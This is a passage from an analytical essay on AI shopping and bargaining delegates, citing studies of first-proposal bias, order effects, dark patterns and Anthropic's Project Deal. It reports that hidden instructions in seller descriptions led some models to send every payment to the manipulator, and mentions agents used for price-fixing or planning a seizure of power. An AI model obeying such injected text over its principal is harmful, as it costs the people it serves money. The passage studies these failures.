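To measure *first-proposal bias*, Bansal and colleagues recorded whether each agent bought from the first, second or third business to send it a proposal. If the order made no difference, each would win about a third of the time. The first proposal won 60–100% of the time, and the third almost never did. They report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. In the mildest case they report, GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage.

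The strongest models showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results. They seem to have been able to compare the businesses on a list, but when an acceptable proposal arrived, they often paid without waiting for another.

Suppose one restaurant replies in one second and charges $30 for a meal, while another replies in five seconds and charges $24 for the same meal. A delegate that accepts the first offer costs its principal $6 to save four seconds. If most delegates behave this way, the first restaurant has no reason to lower its price, and the second gains more from a faster computer than from better food. These delegates would give a first-mover advantage to a centrally directed AI organization that can answer every request immediately, and it would win customers without offering them anything better.

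The 10- to 30-fold figure measures only how often early proposals won, not how much customers lost or how much better a later offer would have to be to overcome the delay.

### Collecting offers before choosing

The obvious remedy is for the delegate to wait, collect several offers and then choose, as in a batch auction. A short wait is enough to get most of the benefit. If prices are spread evenly between $20 and $40, the lowest of n independent offers averages

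20 + 20/(n + 1) dollars.

The first offer averages $30, the best of three averages $25 and the best of nine $22. Waiting for 99 offers instead of nine would save only another $1.80. Since sellers' agents can reply within seconds, a delegate could probably wait for nine offers and still finish within a minute.

Most models can compare offers once they have them side by side. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between New York hotels and repeated each choice with the order reversed. For 23 models, the choice depended mainly on the hotels. The other five, all small open-weight models, picked the earlier-listed hotel at least 88% of the time.

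A model that compares offers carefully may still weigh price and quality differently from its principal. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and the much smaller Phi-4 Mini at $393. Models in the same family also differed. GPT-5.4's choices put the value of an extra point in a hotel's review score at $107, compared with $222 for its Mini version and $500 for its Nano version. Someone who switches to a cheaper delegate could therefore pay more for hotels. Principals should tell the delegate how much more they would pay for a better room, as well as the most they can spend.

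Order still matters when offers are equally good. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models choose between software tools and found that, when the descriptions were identical, being listed first raised a tool's share of the choices by about 72 percentage points, although Claude favoured the second place. The buyer is no worse off, but a seller listed in the wrong place loses the sale. Listing the tools in random order would give each seller a fair chance.

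Too many options can make an agent's choice worse. When Bansal and colleagues gave agents 100 search results instead of 3, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents still contacted only a few businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results. A delegate therefore needs a good shortlist, and a shopping site that supplies one may favour some businesses over others.

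In *CAVEAT*, the closest test of this problem with models from 2026, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) sent agents to nine simulated shopping sites, where each task had exactly one best product. On neutral versions of the sites, agents bought that product 78.6% of the time. When the same sites added common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings, fees added late in the purchase and claims of scarcity, the rate fell to 17.3%.

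The hardest tasks offered 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason at length, found the best product in 90% of attempts on the neutral site and in none of 50 attempts on the site that used sales techniques. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable. Agents in Magentic Marketplace also stopped looking too soon, but there the sellers' speed determined which one benefited, while here the site's ranking did.

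This habit can be corrected. Li and colleagues had agents write down what the user wanted before browsing, search more widely and check their decision before paying. The procedure raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success on the hardest tasks from 0% to 80%. It did little for the smaller open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, which reached only 4.2% on an easier set. More capable models also did better without the procedure, and later models may have improved further. Still, a delegate may not search thoroughly unless told to.

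Sellers should also submit their offers without seeing each other's. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that in simulated trading, the first offer influenced agents on the other side of the market, even though they were free to start from any price. If everyone can see offers as they arrive, a fast seller may shape the final price without winning the sale. Sealed offers with a common deadline would prevent this.

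### When the other side has the better delegate

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

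As an experiment, Anthropic ran three more versions of the market in parallel. Two of them randomly assigned each person either the strong Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a person roughly an eighth of the price. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

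The people with weaker agents didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' asking prices. In Anthis and colleagues' budget discussions, by contrast, stubborn agents got more for the people they represented.

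Krier responds to concerns about inequality by arguing that good agents will become cheap. He notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and suggests public vouchers for people who can't afford an agent in the meantime. Prices do fall quickly, but the comparison with phones is weak because a better negotiator takes part of its gains from the other party, whereas a better phone doesn't make other people's phones worse. In the noise example, a plant with a much better agent might get $29 from each resident instead of $25. The noise would still stop, but each resident would gain only $1.

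Residents could share one excellent negotiator, each paying a thousandth of its price. They would then depend on a single agent, with the same risks as letting one expert agent vote for many people. Another option is to test delegates as Anthropic did, by running the same negotiation with several models and telling people how the results differ.

Sellers can also manipulate delegates. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses add invented awards, false warnings about competitors or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and some smaller models to send every payment to the manipulator. Ordinary sales talk also swayed all five models in *Advertising to Agents*, which preferred tools with boastful descriptions. A warning in their instructions helped only one of them.

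Price tricks of the kind Shahidi and colleagues predicted also work on recent models. When Li and colleagues showed one product's full price only on its own page, a smaller version of GPT-5.6 made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 attempts. All 35 wrong purchases were of that product.

A marketplace could reduce the problem by making sellers enter prices and features in fixed fields and hiding their sales text from agents. Krier expects competition to help, because people will abandon agents that serve them badly. But people can do this only if they notice the bad service, and those in Project Deal mostly didn't notice it.

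### The fast organization can bargain too

A centrally directed AI organization can use the same tools without having to find out what a thousand different principals want, and it can also use its speed to divide those principals.

Suppose the plant wants to expand, which would cost each resident another $30, and local rules require 501 signatures. The plant's agents offer $10 to each of the first 501 residents who sign. A resident is $10 better off signing unless hers is the deciding signature, so delegates that consider only their own principals' interests will hurry to sign. The plant pays $5,010 for permission to impose a $30,000 loss on the residents. With faster delegates, this could happen before any resident has heard of the offer.

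The residents' delegates could instead agree to sign only as a group. Krier thinks such coalitions could form almost instantly. They are the strongest part of his proposal, because many people lose to a concentrated interest by failing to organize. But the coalition has to form before the plant collects the signatures it needs. A notice period on the offer would make this much more likely. It could be far shorter than one designed for public meetings, because delegates might need only a day to compare offers and consult the residents.

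Making coordination easier for everyone doesn't always favour the public, because companies could also use private bargaining agents to fix prices, and a small group could use them to plan a seizure of power.

An organization that needs people's consent has to wait for it, however fast the organization is. Bargaining protects people less if the organization can act without their consent or break its promises afterwards. Krier discusses a version of this problem in politics, where nobody can enforce a contract against a ruler who controls the courts. He hopes that public records and automated audits would make promises harder to break, but he accepts that bargaining depends on a state that enforces the law.

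### What still takes weeks

Delegates shorten only some of the steps in a deal. The table gives plausible times for the plant and its neighbours.

| Step | Without delegates | With delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the residents affected and what quiet is worth to them | 3 weeks | 1 hour |
| Drafting terms and exchanging offers | 4 weeks | 1 hour |
| Residents considering terms they haven't authorized | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
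| Fitting silencers to the machines | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |

The total falls from 17 weeks to just over 10 and, by Amdahl's law, faster delegates would barely reduce it further.

Residents could remove the two-week wait by giving their delegates a mandate in advance, such as permission to spend up to $25 on quiet. But that mandate wouldn't cover an unexpected proposal. If the plant offered to stop the noise in return for support for a new road, a delegate could explain the offer in seconds, but the resident it represents might never have thought about the road. She may need to talk to her neighbours before she knows what she wants, and if the delegate guesses her answer, it is choosing a goal for her.

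How often a delegate consults its principal also matters. In simulated supply contracts, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that AI buyers and sellers closed 98–99% of their deals in about three rounds. They captured about 95% of the possible gain, but only about 66% when each round of delay had a cost. That cost hardly matters in most real deals if a round takes two seconds, but three rounds take days if each side has to ask its principal overnight before every reply. A mandate mostly avoids that delay.

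Enforcement can be quick when a machine can measure whether each side has done its part. The residents could put their money in an account that pays the plant only after microphones record a month of quiet. The month would still have to pass, and if the plant claimed the microphones had picked up traffic, someone would have to investigate. Software can present the evidence in minutes, but a court may take months to decide the case and order payment.
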